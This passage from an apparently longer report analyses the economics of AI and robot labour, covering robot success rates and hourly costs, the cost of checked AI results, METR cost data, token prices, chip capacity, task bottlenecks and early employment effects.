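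These results are less useful for forecasting than the scaling laws for text. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question" because good interaction data is scarce. Many studies measure how well a model predicts actions, which only weakly predicts whether the robot succeeds. Trials on real robots are also slow, so most success rates come from tens or hundreds of attempts.

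Precision may be a separate problem. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a system can generalise well to new objects and still be too clumsy for fine work. *Physical AI* gives a formula, fitted to simulated tasks, for the number of demonstrations N that a robot needs to reach a fixed success rate:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the permitted error, c is the finest precision the system can reach, and m and n are constants. Suppose c is 1 millimetre and m is 2, using base-10 logarithms. Tightening the tolerance from 3 millimetres to 2 takes ten times as many demonstrations, and going from 2 to 1.5 takes another hundred times as many. No amount of data gets the robot to 1 millimetre, but a wrist camera or a more skilled demonstrator can lower c, which may bring that tolerance within reach.

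### Homes and factories

In a 2025 contest using simulated homes, the best system fully completed 12.4% of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. With credit for partly finished tasks, it scored about 26%. The best system on an older simulated test, with shorter and simpler tasks, scored 89.4%.

Models have since become better at tasks they weren't trained on. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data. An earlier model, π0.5, could already control robots in homes it had never seen, though the company called it "far from perfect". In March 2026, the company announced a memory system for robot tasks longer than ten minutes. By then, software agents could finish some tasks that take a person many hours.

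Factories are easier for robots because the surroundings change less. A humanoid robot from Figure AI spent 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 running hours, or about 72 an hour. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives results from two Chinese companies. Aitu's garment robot successfully separated pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for one product and one type of fabric. PIABOT's G2 did a job on seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker had taken 18.

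A robot with a high success rate can still be slow. In June, the head of Aitu said its robot worked at only 20% to 30% of a person's efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The robot needed ten seconds to put a piece of cloth on the table. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports the same problem with robots in car factories.

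The time between failures also matters, because somebody has to deal with each one. If a robot handles a piece every 20 seconds, a 97% success rate means a failure about every 11 minutes. PIABOT says that in another trial, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That is far better, but a trial that short can't rule out an error rate of one in 760, or one every 2.7 hours. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models told the developer that each version had been faster and more reliable, but the company still had a team that stepped in remotely.

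### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis took more than a decade to go from research to wide use. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In California, Waymo's paid trips rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025. By then it had roughly 2,500 cars and provided about 450,000 trips a week across its US cities, according to Stanford HAI. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up from 1.5 million in 2022.

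Waymo's cars appear to be safer than human drivers, according to the company's own figures. They had eight injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 198 that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo's driverless cars took much more than training a large model. The company combined trained networks with lasers, radar, cameras, detailed maps and years of testing. Its services operate mainly where the weather is good, and remote staff can help the cars when necessary. Once the system worked, though, Waymo could expand quickly by adding cars and cities.

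Driving is also easier to automate than most manual work for two reasons. Cars record data whenever people drive them, so one study could use 500,000 hours of driving to show that performance improves predictably as computation increases. And a car has to avoid objects, without the constant handling that cooking or repair work requires.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's hourly cost is roughly:

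price / (years of life × hours per year) + yearly upkeep / hours per year + supervisor's hourly cost / number of robots supervised

Yee and colleagues put the price of an advanced, safe humanoid at $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and say it would need to fall to about $20,000 to $50,000 for large-scale adoption. The costs in the table are based on a life of five years, 4,000 hours of work a year, yearly upkeep of 10% of the price, and one supervisor costing $30 an hour for every ten robots. They exclude electricity, which is cheap by comparison. The last column shows the cost of an hour of human work if the robot is a quarter as fast as a person, like Aitu's.

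| Price | Purchase, per hour | Upkeep, per hour | Supervision, per hour | Total at human speed | Total at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $3.00 | $40.50 | $162 |
| $150,000 | $7.50 | $3.75 | $3.00 | $14.25 | $57 |
| $50,000 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $3.00 | $6.75 | $27 |
| $20,000 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $18 |

Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour. A $150,000 robot would cost less if it worked as fast as a person, but at a quarter of that speed, only the $20,000 robot would cost less. The hourly cost also depends on how much the robot is used. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, and at the BMW robot's rate of use, a $150,000 robot would cost about $36 an hour even at human speed.

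Supervision is the largest cost of using cheap robots. A robot that fails every few minutes needs close supervision, so it is expensive to use whatever its purchase price. If one person could watch only two robots, a $20,000 robot would cost $16.50 to do an hour's worth of human work at human speed, and $66 at a quarter of that speed.

Robots would also have to be very cheap to compete in the countries where most manual workers live. Where a worker costs $5 an hour and a supervisor $6, the $20,000 robot at quarter speed would still cost more than the worker, at $8.40 for the same work.

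Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. A robot working round the clock at a quarter of a person's speed would do six hours of human work a day. If Aitu's robot hasn't become much faster since June, it would have to cost less than about 13 months of one worker's wages to pay for itself in 18 months, even before upkeep. That price could be realistic for a simple machine that does one job, but not for the advanced humanoids in the table.

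### More data and better hardware, or new ideas?

Optimists think robots need the same kind of training as language models, plus better hands and sensors. Legged robots support this view, since developers now routinely train them to walk entirely in simulation, and they can then walk on real ground without further training. Simulation can also help robots learn to handle objects. *Physical AI* reports that a vision-language-action model (VLA) pretrained only on 630,000 simulated examples matched a model of the same design that had learned mostly from real robots.

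Some robot errors that look like basic flaws have known remedies. A robot trained only on successful demonstrations hasn't learned how to recover from a mistake, so one error leads to another. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can produce a hundred times the error. If training also includes corrections for the situations the robot gets itself into, error grows only in proportion to length, as long as the mistakes are recoverable. Researchers knew this by 2011, but corrections take a lot of human time to collect.

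Touch is the best argument that current methods lack something important. Simulators work well for tasks that depend on shapes and positions, but badly for those that depend on friction, bending or slipping. They also model touch sensors only roughly, and the cheapest real recordings contain no force data. More simulated practice won't help if the simulation leaves out something important. *Physical AI* describes a robot that opens a simulated drawer easily but gets stuck on the real one because of its soft-close mechanism. Engineers can add the mechanism to the simulation once they find it, but a robot working in strangers' kitchens would keep encountering others that the simulation lacks.

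Robots also have to learn after deployment. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe how robots improve before they start work, or with extra computation during a single task. They don't show whether a robot that spends months in a workshop will turn its experience into lasting skills. Experienced machine operators can tell from a sound or a vibration that something is wrong. Chinese engineers told 潮新闻 that robots still struggle with this kind of knowledge and with unexpected events. LeCun and others hope that world models will help.

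This report counts better sensors, cheaper robot hands and more recordings of physical work as engineering, not breakthroughs in how machines learn. These improvements could plausibly automate much repetitive factory and warehouse work, because employers can control the surroundings. Repair, care and household work are more likely to need a new algorithm, because each home or patient is different and a mistake can do real damage. Even if no new algorithm is needed, physical work will probably take longer to automate than desk work, because companies have to build the robots and much of the data comes from machines and people moving at ordinary speed.

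Millidge told Patel that a lasting gap between simulation and reality would be his "default scenario" if AI had not transformed the world by 2036 and learning on the job remained unsolved, though he thinks this unlikely. He compared it to Moravec's paradox, because people keep expecting the next feat to change everything and then find that it doesn't. He was talking about AI in general, but the problem is harder for robots, because developers can often let an office agent practise on the real software but can't copy a kitchen exactly.

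## What AI labour costs compared with human labour

A software agent, like a robot, costs more if someone has to stand by to deal with its failures. The computing is usually cheap. One estimate puts the cost of the tokens at about 3% of what a person would charge for software tasks at the limit of an agent's ability, where half of its attempts fail. The employer also has to pay someone to check which attempts failed.

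### The cost of an accepted result

The figure to compare with a wage is the cost of a result that someone has checked and accepted:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

At a 50% success rate, an employer pays on average for two attempts and two checks to get one usable result. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler calculation, dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a model never solves a problem, this cost is infinite and a human expert is the cheaper choice.

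Take a task that an engineer does in eight hours at $120 an hour, for $960. An AI attempt costs 3% of that, or $29, and succeeds half the time. If an engineer needs an hour to check each attempt, an accepted result costs about $298 on average. If checking takes four hours, it costs about $1,018, more than paying the engineer to do the task. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

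| Checking time per attempt | 20% success | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a free automatic test) | $144 | $58 | $36 |
| 1 hour | $744 | $298 | $186 |
| 4 hours | $2,544 | $1,018 | $636 |

AI is cheaper when the combined cost of an attempt and its check, as a share of the human price, is less than the success rate. In the example, an attempt costs 3% of the human price and the success rate is 50%, so checking must take less than 47% of the eight hours, or about three and three-quarter hours. Cheaper tokens would hardly change this limit. Even with free tokens, four hours of checking per attempt would make an accepted result cost $960, the same as the human price.

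Long tasks leave less time for checking because agents succeed at fewer of them. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 6% chance of completing a month of work, so checking that work would have to take less than about five hours for the agent to cost less than a human. Dividing the month into 20 one-day tasks would be much cheaper. The agent would succeed at about 87% of attempts, and with an hour of checking for each, the month would cost about 18% of the human price. But someone has to be able to divide the work cleanly beforehand, which can be the hard part.

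The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. If the engineer misses one bad result in five, the cost per accepted result falls from $298 to $248 because the employer accepts more of the work, but a sixth of the accepted work is wrong. If each mistake costs $5,000 to fix later, that adds about $830 to the average accepted result and makes the AI more expensive than the person, whose own mistakes also cost something. Automatic tests miss failures too. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests, so a change they would accept cost about twice what the tests implied.

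The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. GPT-5 failed all six attempts at about a third of the METR tasks near its limit, so an employer might do better to try once and give the failures to a person. In the example, the attempt and an hour of checking cost $149, and a person then does the task for $960 in the half of cases where the agent fails, so the average cost is $629. The saving is smaller than with successful retries, but the break-even point is the same. METR (2026) notes that GDPval's cost figures also include expert review and human rework.

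Low success rates can make AI work expensive even when each attempt costs little. In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and succeeded at about 16% of them. Each accepted project could therefore have cost up to about $950 in tokens, while the freelancers' projects had cost $633 on average. Actual spending may have been well below the limit, so the agent wasn't necessarily more expensive, but there was little room left to pay for checking its work.

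### Can AI do the checking?

An AI checker would remove most of the labour cost. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that selects the best of several attempts at a task for $1.44 with Gemini 3.5 Flash or $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. If a $3.92 check were as good as an hour of checking by an engineer, an accepted result in the example would cost about $65.

It is hard to know when that assumption holds. Choosing the best of several attempts doesn't establish that the best one is good enough. If all the attempts share an error, comparing them may not reveal it, and *VeriHarness*'s checks missed some shared errors. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed more than twice as many projects as human evaluators did. AI checking looks most promising for work that the checker can test by running it, but checking that kind of work was already cheap.

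The value placed on people's time can affect how AI systems compare on cost. *EULER* (2026) tests a system of several agents that looks for useful links between distant areas of mathematics. With expert time valued at $200 an hour, the system cost 1.12 times as much per verified solution as a simpler search, though the uncertainty was large enough that the system might have been cheaper. The ratio was 1.03 at $100 an hour and 1.21 at $400. It rises with the hourly rate because the system uses more expert time than the simpler search.

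Those figures leave out 552 hours of one-time development. At $200 an hour, that is about $110,000, which would add $1,100 to the cost of each problem if the system solved a hundred of them and about a dollar if it solved a hundred thousand. Setting up an agent for a rare job can therefore cost more than paying a person to do it, even if each attempt is almost free.

### Two readings of METR's cost data

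In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how the cost of AI agents was changing as their time horizons grew. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, AI's cost stays at the same multiple of human cost. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less cost-competitive with people even as they become more capable.

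Ord used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that shows how each model's horizon grew as METR let it spend more on each task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost. Ord marked the point where that cost was lowest, which he called the sweet spot, and a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more per hour near the limit of the task lengths they could handle. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on 90-minute tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected practical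 uses of AI to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

He was cautious about the comparison with wages because OpenAI's models looked suspiciously expensive. METR seemed to have estimated their costs from o1, an older model, and correcting this might make the estimates several times lower.

A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual attempts instead of the chart. It estimated the cost of each attempt by multiplying its token count by an average price, then divided that cost by what a person would have cost. For each model, it used successful attempts on tasks close in length to that model's 50% horizon. The median ratio for the best recent models was about 3%, and the ratio had not risen as models improved.

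The author also tested what would happen if employers refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human price, by counting only successful attempts that cost no more than this cap. With caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second, the horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

The two analyses reach different results mainly because they use different spending figures. Ord divided the *most* a model could spend on any task by its horizon. A higher limit lengthens the horizon partly by letting the model finish a few tasks much longer than the horizon, and those tasks determine how high the limit has to be. Ord's method required a limit of more than $10 for GPT-5 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. The reply estimates that the method overstates hourly costs by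 9 to 64 times, depending on the model, a variation large enough to create or hide a trend across models.

The reply is more convincing about what a typical success costs, but agents may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failures raised the figures for OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose failed attempts were expensive, though there was still no upward trend. The prices are approximate because METR's data doesn't separate the tokens a model reads from the more expensive ones it writes.

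Neither analysis includes the cost of checking, which was by far the largest expense in the eight-hour example. Both also rely on METR's tidy tasks, and the cost ratio can be very different for other work. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC games cost about 19 times what a human tester earned for solving one game.

### When more spending stops helping

Ord also worried more broadly that the last bit of performance is expensive, and METR has since measured this directly. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones.

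METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two of the most active contributors gave METR estimates that implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, METR estimated that a 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500.

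The agents started from a record set in March 2026, with budgets of about $10,000 a run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project.

In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing for experiments, not on tokens. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't help them find larger improvements.

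Agents do well on small budgets, but an employer who pays for several small runs won't necessarily get much more work done. METR compares the work to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, a second run finds mostly the same apples. On a problem like this, extra spending eventually stops helping, and cheaper tokens wouldn't change that because the limit is the agent's ability. Several newer models have since overtaken the ones METR tested, and they may be able to do harder parts of the work.

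### Cheaper tokens, and more of them

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and competition.

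Falling prices make high computing costs a temporary obstacle for any task that AI can already do. A system that now costs a thousand times as much as a person would match the person's cost in three years if prices fell tenfold a year, or in a little over four if they fell fivefold. The trend may not last that long, and it was measured on tests with known answers, but it would have to slow a great deal for price alone to delay automation by decades.

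A cheaper model isn't always as capable as the one it replaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, which was the company's best model eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares the two on 23 benchmarks, and Luna scored higher on nine and lower on 14. On a test of recalling details from long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. An employer could save 80% by using Luna for short tasks, but it might miss important details in a long case file.

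While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this rise to larger models and longer reasoning. About half of the measured progress on the science test came with higher spending. The two trends are compatible because last year's hardest tasks become much cheaper while developers spend more to achieve this year's.

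Agents use more tokens because they plan, run tests and try again. A coding task can take 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026). HPE, not the magazine's editors, produced the original article, which recommends computing equipment that HPE sells.

Today's prices could also understate what AI labour costs if AI companies are selling tokens at a loss. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that OpenAI charges about twice what it costs to run its models, and that the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2.6 charges close to cost. These guesses leave out the cost of training. But other companies can run open models too, so an employer who found one good enough wouldn't depend on a single company selling at a loss.

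### Bills larger than salaries

Some employers now spend more on AI than on the people using it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports several cases of high spending. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team spent far more on computing than on staff. A software engineer in Stockholm thought he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Some heavy users had token bills above $150,000 a month, and Uber's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April.

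These reports do not prove that AI costs more than human labour, because a bill depends on the amount of work done as well as the cost of each task. Suppose an engineer costs $20,000 a month and uses $30,000 of tokens in that time. If she and her agents produce what four engineers used to, one engineer's monthly output now costs the firm $12,500 instead of $20,000. If they produce only 20% more than she did alone, it costs about $41,700.

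Some of the spending is waste. Landymore describes "tokenmaxxing", in which engineers compete to use the most tokens, and reports that Meta's performance reviews depend partly on how much AI its employees use. Agents can also get stuck in loops or repeat failed attempts. According to the HPE article, consumption also varies by a factor of about 450 between the heaviest and lightest users on the same licence.

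Other spending buys work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as trying 50 versions of a design to see which is fastest. The work may be worthwhile, but comparing its cost with wages doesn't show much, because it would otherwise not have been done. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its computing costs may also include training and experiments that have little to do with replacing labour.

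The HPE article suggests dividing the total cost of AI-assisted development, including salaries, by the number of code changes that pass review and go into the product, while tracking defects. That is close to the cost per accepted result, but the firms in these stories haven't published that figure. A daily allowance is easier to judge. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy two and a half hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. The full allowance pays for itself if the agents save more time than that or produce something of equal value.

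OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They know these tools well, so this is some evidence that the tools are worth using. But Epoch values the usage at public prices, which OpenAI doesn't have to pay.

### How many AI workers could the chips run?

AI can do most work only if there are enough chips to run it. Epoch AI estimated in May that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 6 billion tokens a second. This assumes they run a model like Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5, and that each request contains 25,000 tokens of context. With 128,000 tokens of context, as in a long coding session, the chips could produce 500 million tokens a second.

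We can convert this capacity into a number of workers by assuming that each agent writes 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch's estimate. An agent running continuously works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. We also assume that a fifth of the capacity is available for this work, and that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch projects.

| | 25,000-token requests | 128,000-token requests |
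|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once, end of 2025 | 171 million | 14 million |
| Equivalent full-time workers | 720 million | 60 million |
| Using a fifth of the capacity | 144 million | 12 million |
| The same share, end of 2026 | 490 million | 41 million |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so the answer depends heavily on how much context the work needs, and also on how much an agent gets done in an hour. Agents usually work faster than people on well-defined software tasks, so the table's figures may be too low there. They are too high for work that agents fail half the time or that needs a more capable model.

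*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do on chips produced from 2025 to 2027, based on the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Running today's best agents, these chips could match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could match the hours of about 8 billion. These figures assume that all of the chips' capacity is used to run agents, and they count hours worked, not the quality of the work.

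Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch's rough indicators in May suggested that demand for tokens, at a given price and model size, was growing about tenfold a year. If demand is outgrowing capacity, the price of using the largest models should rise.

Li and Bye also see the opposite risk, an oversupply of agents. If a fifth of the capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, there could be a glut of agents and lower prices.

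Only a severe shortage would make AI uncompetitive on tasks that are quick to check. In the eight-hour example with an hour of checking, the price of an attempt could rise more than twelvefold, from $29 to $360, before an accepted result cost as much as having a person do the task.

### Scarce chips and comparative advantage

Even if AI became better than people at every task, a shortage of chips could keep people employed. For an employer, the relevant cost of using an AI agent is its opportunity cost, the value of the other work it could be doing. People have a comparative advantage in the tasks where AI's lead over them is smallest.

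Suppose an agent can do as much drug research in an hour as a person does in ten, or process as many invoices as a clerk does in two. If laboratories have enough research to keep every agent busy and will pay $500 for each agent-hour, anyone who wants an agent to process invoices has to match that price. A clerk earning $25 an hour would do the same work in two hours for $50, so the clerk keeps the job despite being slower. Epoch expects something similar within AI, with the largest models going to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

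The clerk's position depends on chips remaining scarce. If developers build enough chips to do all the research the laboratories want, the price of an agent-hour will fall towards the cost of running the agent. If that price fell to $4, a clerk could charge no more than about $2 an hour to process invoices, leaving aside the cost of checking. Comparative advantage means people will always have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

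A chip shortage also does little to protect workers from competition with small models. Li and Bye's figures imply that the cheaper model needs about a tenth to a sixtieth of the hardware the best models need for the same working hours. If a small model can process the invoices as quickly with a fortieth of the chip capacity, matching the laboratories' price for that capacity costs $12.50 instead of $500, which is less than the clerk's $50.

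## From automating tasks to replacing jobs

A job consists of several tasks, and an employer usually needs all of them done. An AI system that processes invoices more cheaply than a clerk may still not replace the clerk, who also phones suppliers, questions orders that make no sense and answers to the boss when money goes missing.

### The tenth that remains

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on a tax return, nine collecting documents and filling in forms, and one talking to the client and deciding what to claim. If AI did the nine hours of work instantly and for free, the accountant could finish ten returns in the time one used to take. Better AI couldn't raise that number, because each return would still take an hour of a person's time.

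If AI does a share s of the work without taking any of the worker's time, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), which is ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. At 100% there is no limit, and the worker is no longer needed. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If AI does 90% of a tax return that used to take an accountant ten hours, and the accountant spends half an hour checking it, output rises 6.7-fold instead of tenfold.

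The remaining tenth of the work preserves the occupation, but not every job in it. A firm with 100 accountants needs only ten if clients want as many tax returns as before, or 30 if lower prices lead them to want three times as many. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates these two effects. AI takes over some workers' tasks, but it also makes the whole firm more productive, which can lead it to hire.

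*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives examples of both outcomes. Mechanised looms put many thousands of hand-weavers out of work in the early nineteenth century. By contrast, the economist David Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless.

Tawil explains why it is often hard for a firm to split the bundle and have a few people do all the client meetings. A financial manager who leaves the modelling to AI may still have to work through the model to understand its assumptions. An accountant who hasn't seen the documents may need more than an hour with the client.

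### What the elasticity does

The tenfold limit assumes that every return needs exactly one hour of human work. Often a firm can bend the recipe a little, for example by sending the client a clearer letter and holding a shorter meeting. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output.
- A is the amount of work of the kind AI can do, and H is the amount of work that only people can do. Y, A and H all start at 1.
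- θ is the share of the original cost that went on the work AI can do.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other.

When σ is near 0, the firm needs human and AI work in nearly fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and output hits a ceiling however much AI work the firm adds. When σ is 1 or above, enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work, so output has no ceiling.

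The table shows the maximum output per worker if AI's part of the work becomes free and unlimited and people spend all their time on the rest.

| Elasticity (σ) | AI does 50% of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.25 | 2.5× | 22× |
| 0.6 | 5.7× | 316× |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Automation can therefore have a large effect even when a bottleneck remains. With an elasticity of 0.6, the tenth of tasks that humans still do limits output, but at more than 300 times the old level.

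### One parameter, two professions

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings Institution paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use the same kind of function to explain why many economists expect modest effects from AI and many technologists expect explosive growth. They divide the economy into physical production and "intelligence", meaning all work that people can do remotely. In their model, if the two sectors are complements, output levels off even when AI takes over the whole intelligence sector, because someone or something still has to build the house or teach the class. They call this intelligence saturation.

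If physical production starts with 30% of income and can't expand, unlimited intelligence raises total output about sixfold at their baseline elasticity of 0.6. The increase is only 1.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, but about 50,000-fold at 0.9. Two people who agree about everything AI can do could therefore still disagree this much about its effects if they assume different elasticities.

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu took the 0.6 from studies of how US manufacturers substitute machines for workers, but they use it to predict far larger changes than those studies covered. The limit also depends on physical production growing slowly, so cheap, capable robots would raise it.

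In their baseline simulation, wages rise as automation begins, then fall as it nears completion because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and then level off. Both results can occur even if AI is good at everything in the intelligence sector, so an economist who emphasizes bottlenecks can still accept that current methods will do all desk work.

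Many technologists also disagree with economists about how much work will be left for people. If AI keeps learning the remaining tasks, the human share shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth and then to nothing, and the elasticity no longer matters.

Tawil sorts the public debate into three camps:

- **The alarmed** expect AI to substitute for much white-collar labour within about a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.
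- **The patient**, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take decades, because AI lacks abilities, makes unpredictable errors and forces organisations to change how they work.
- **The excited**, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

In the accountant example, the alarmed expect the remaining tenth to disappear quickly, the patient expect it to stay large for a long time, and the excited expect clients to want many more tax returns. Some of Tawil's evidence for the patient view has weakened since April, because AI systems now do far better on the Remote Labor Index and the ARC-AGI-3 games.

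### More code, not many more products

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is very good at one part of the job and records exist for the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

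| Stage | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort needed at the next, which makes the two strong complements. Part of the decline may instead come from measuring work in lines of code, which is a poor measure because an AI system can easily write more lines than a task needs.

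Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people are slow to find them. Users also have limited time for apps, which would still be true if AI replaced every programmer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief ordered them in June 2025 to double their output. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but this took ten months. When developers were compared with colleagues in the same month, their own use of AI was associated with about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much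 of it came from AI. The firm put no limit on AI spending, so most firms would probably have gained less.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped mainly by having AI do reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

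Bottlenecks can therefore move, since a task that seemed to need a person turned out, at least partly, not to. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so the firm may have created problems that will only appear later.

### Call centres

Call centre jobs look easy to automate fully. The work is talking and typing, many calls are alike, and cheaper service doesn't give people more problems to call about. A forum post, *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, puts the price of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent.

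Yet the decline so far is small. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call center headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. From 2009 until that peak, headcount was never lower at the end of a quarter than a year earlier. It has now fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall is the steepest. Because employment had been growing, it is now more than 5.3% below its earlier trend.

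The timing fits AI chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the fall. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast. But Revelio Labs' figures show that call-centre work in middle-income countries has stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT's launch, while other white-collar work there has kept growing. Moving work to cheaper countries could explain losses in rich ones, but it wouldn't by itself explain a fall in the worldwide total.

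### Employment in exposed occupations

The best recent evidence on jobs in general comes from US payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

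Young workers are a small part of the workforce, so a large effect on them barely changes total employment. Fortune (2026) reports from the same payroll data that employment fell by 0.2% in the most exposed occupations in the year to April and grew by 0.1% in the least exposed. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations, it fell by 3.8%.

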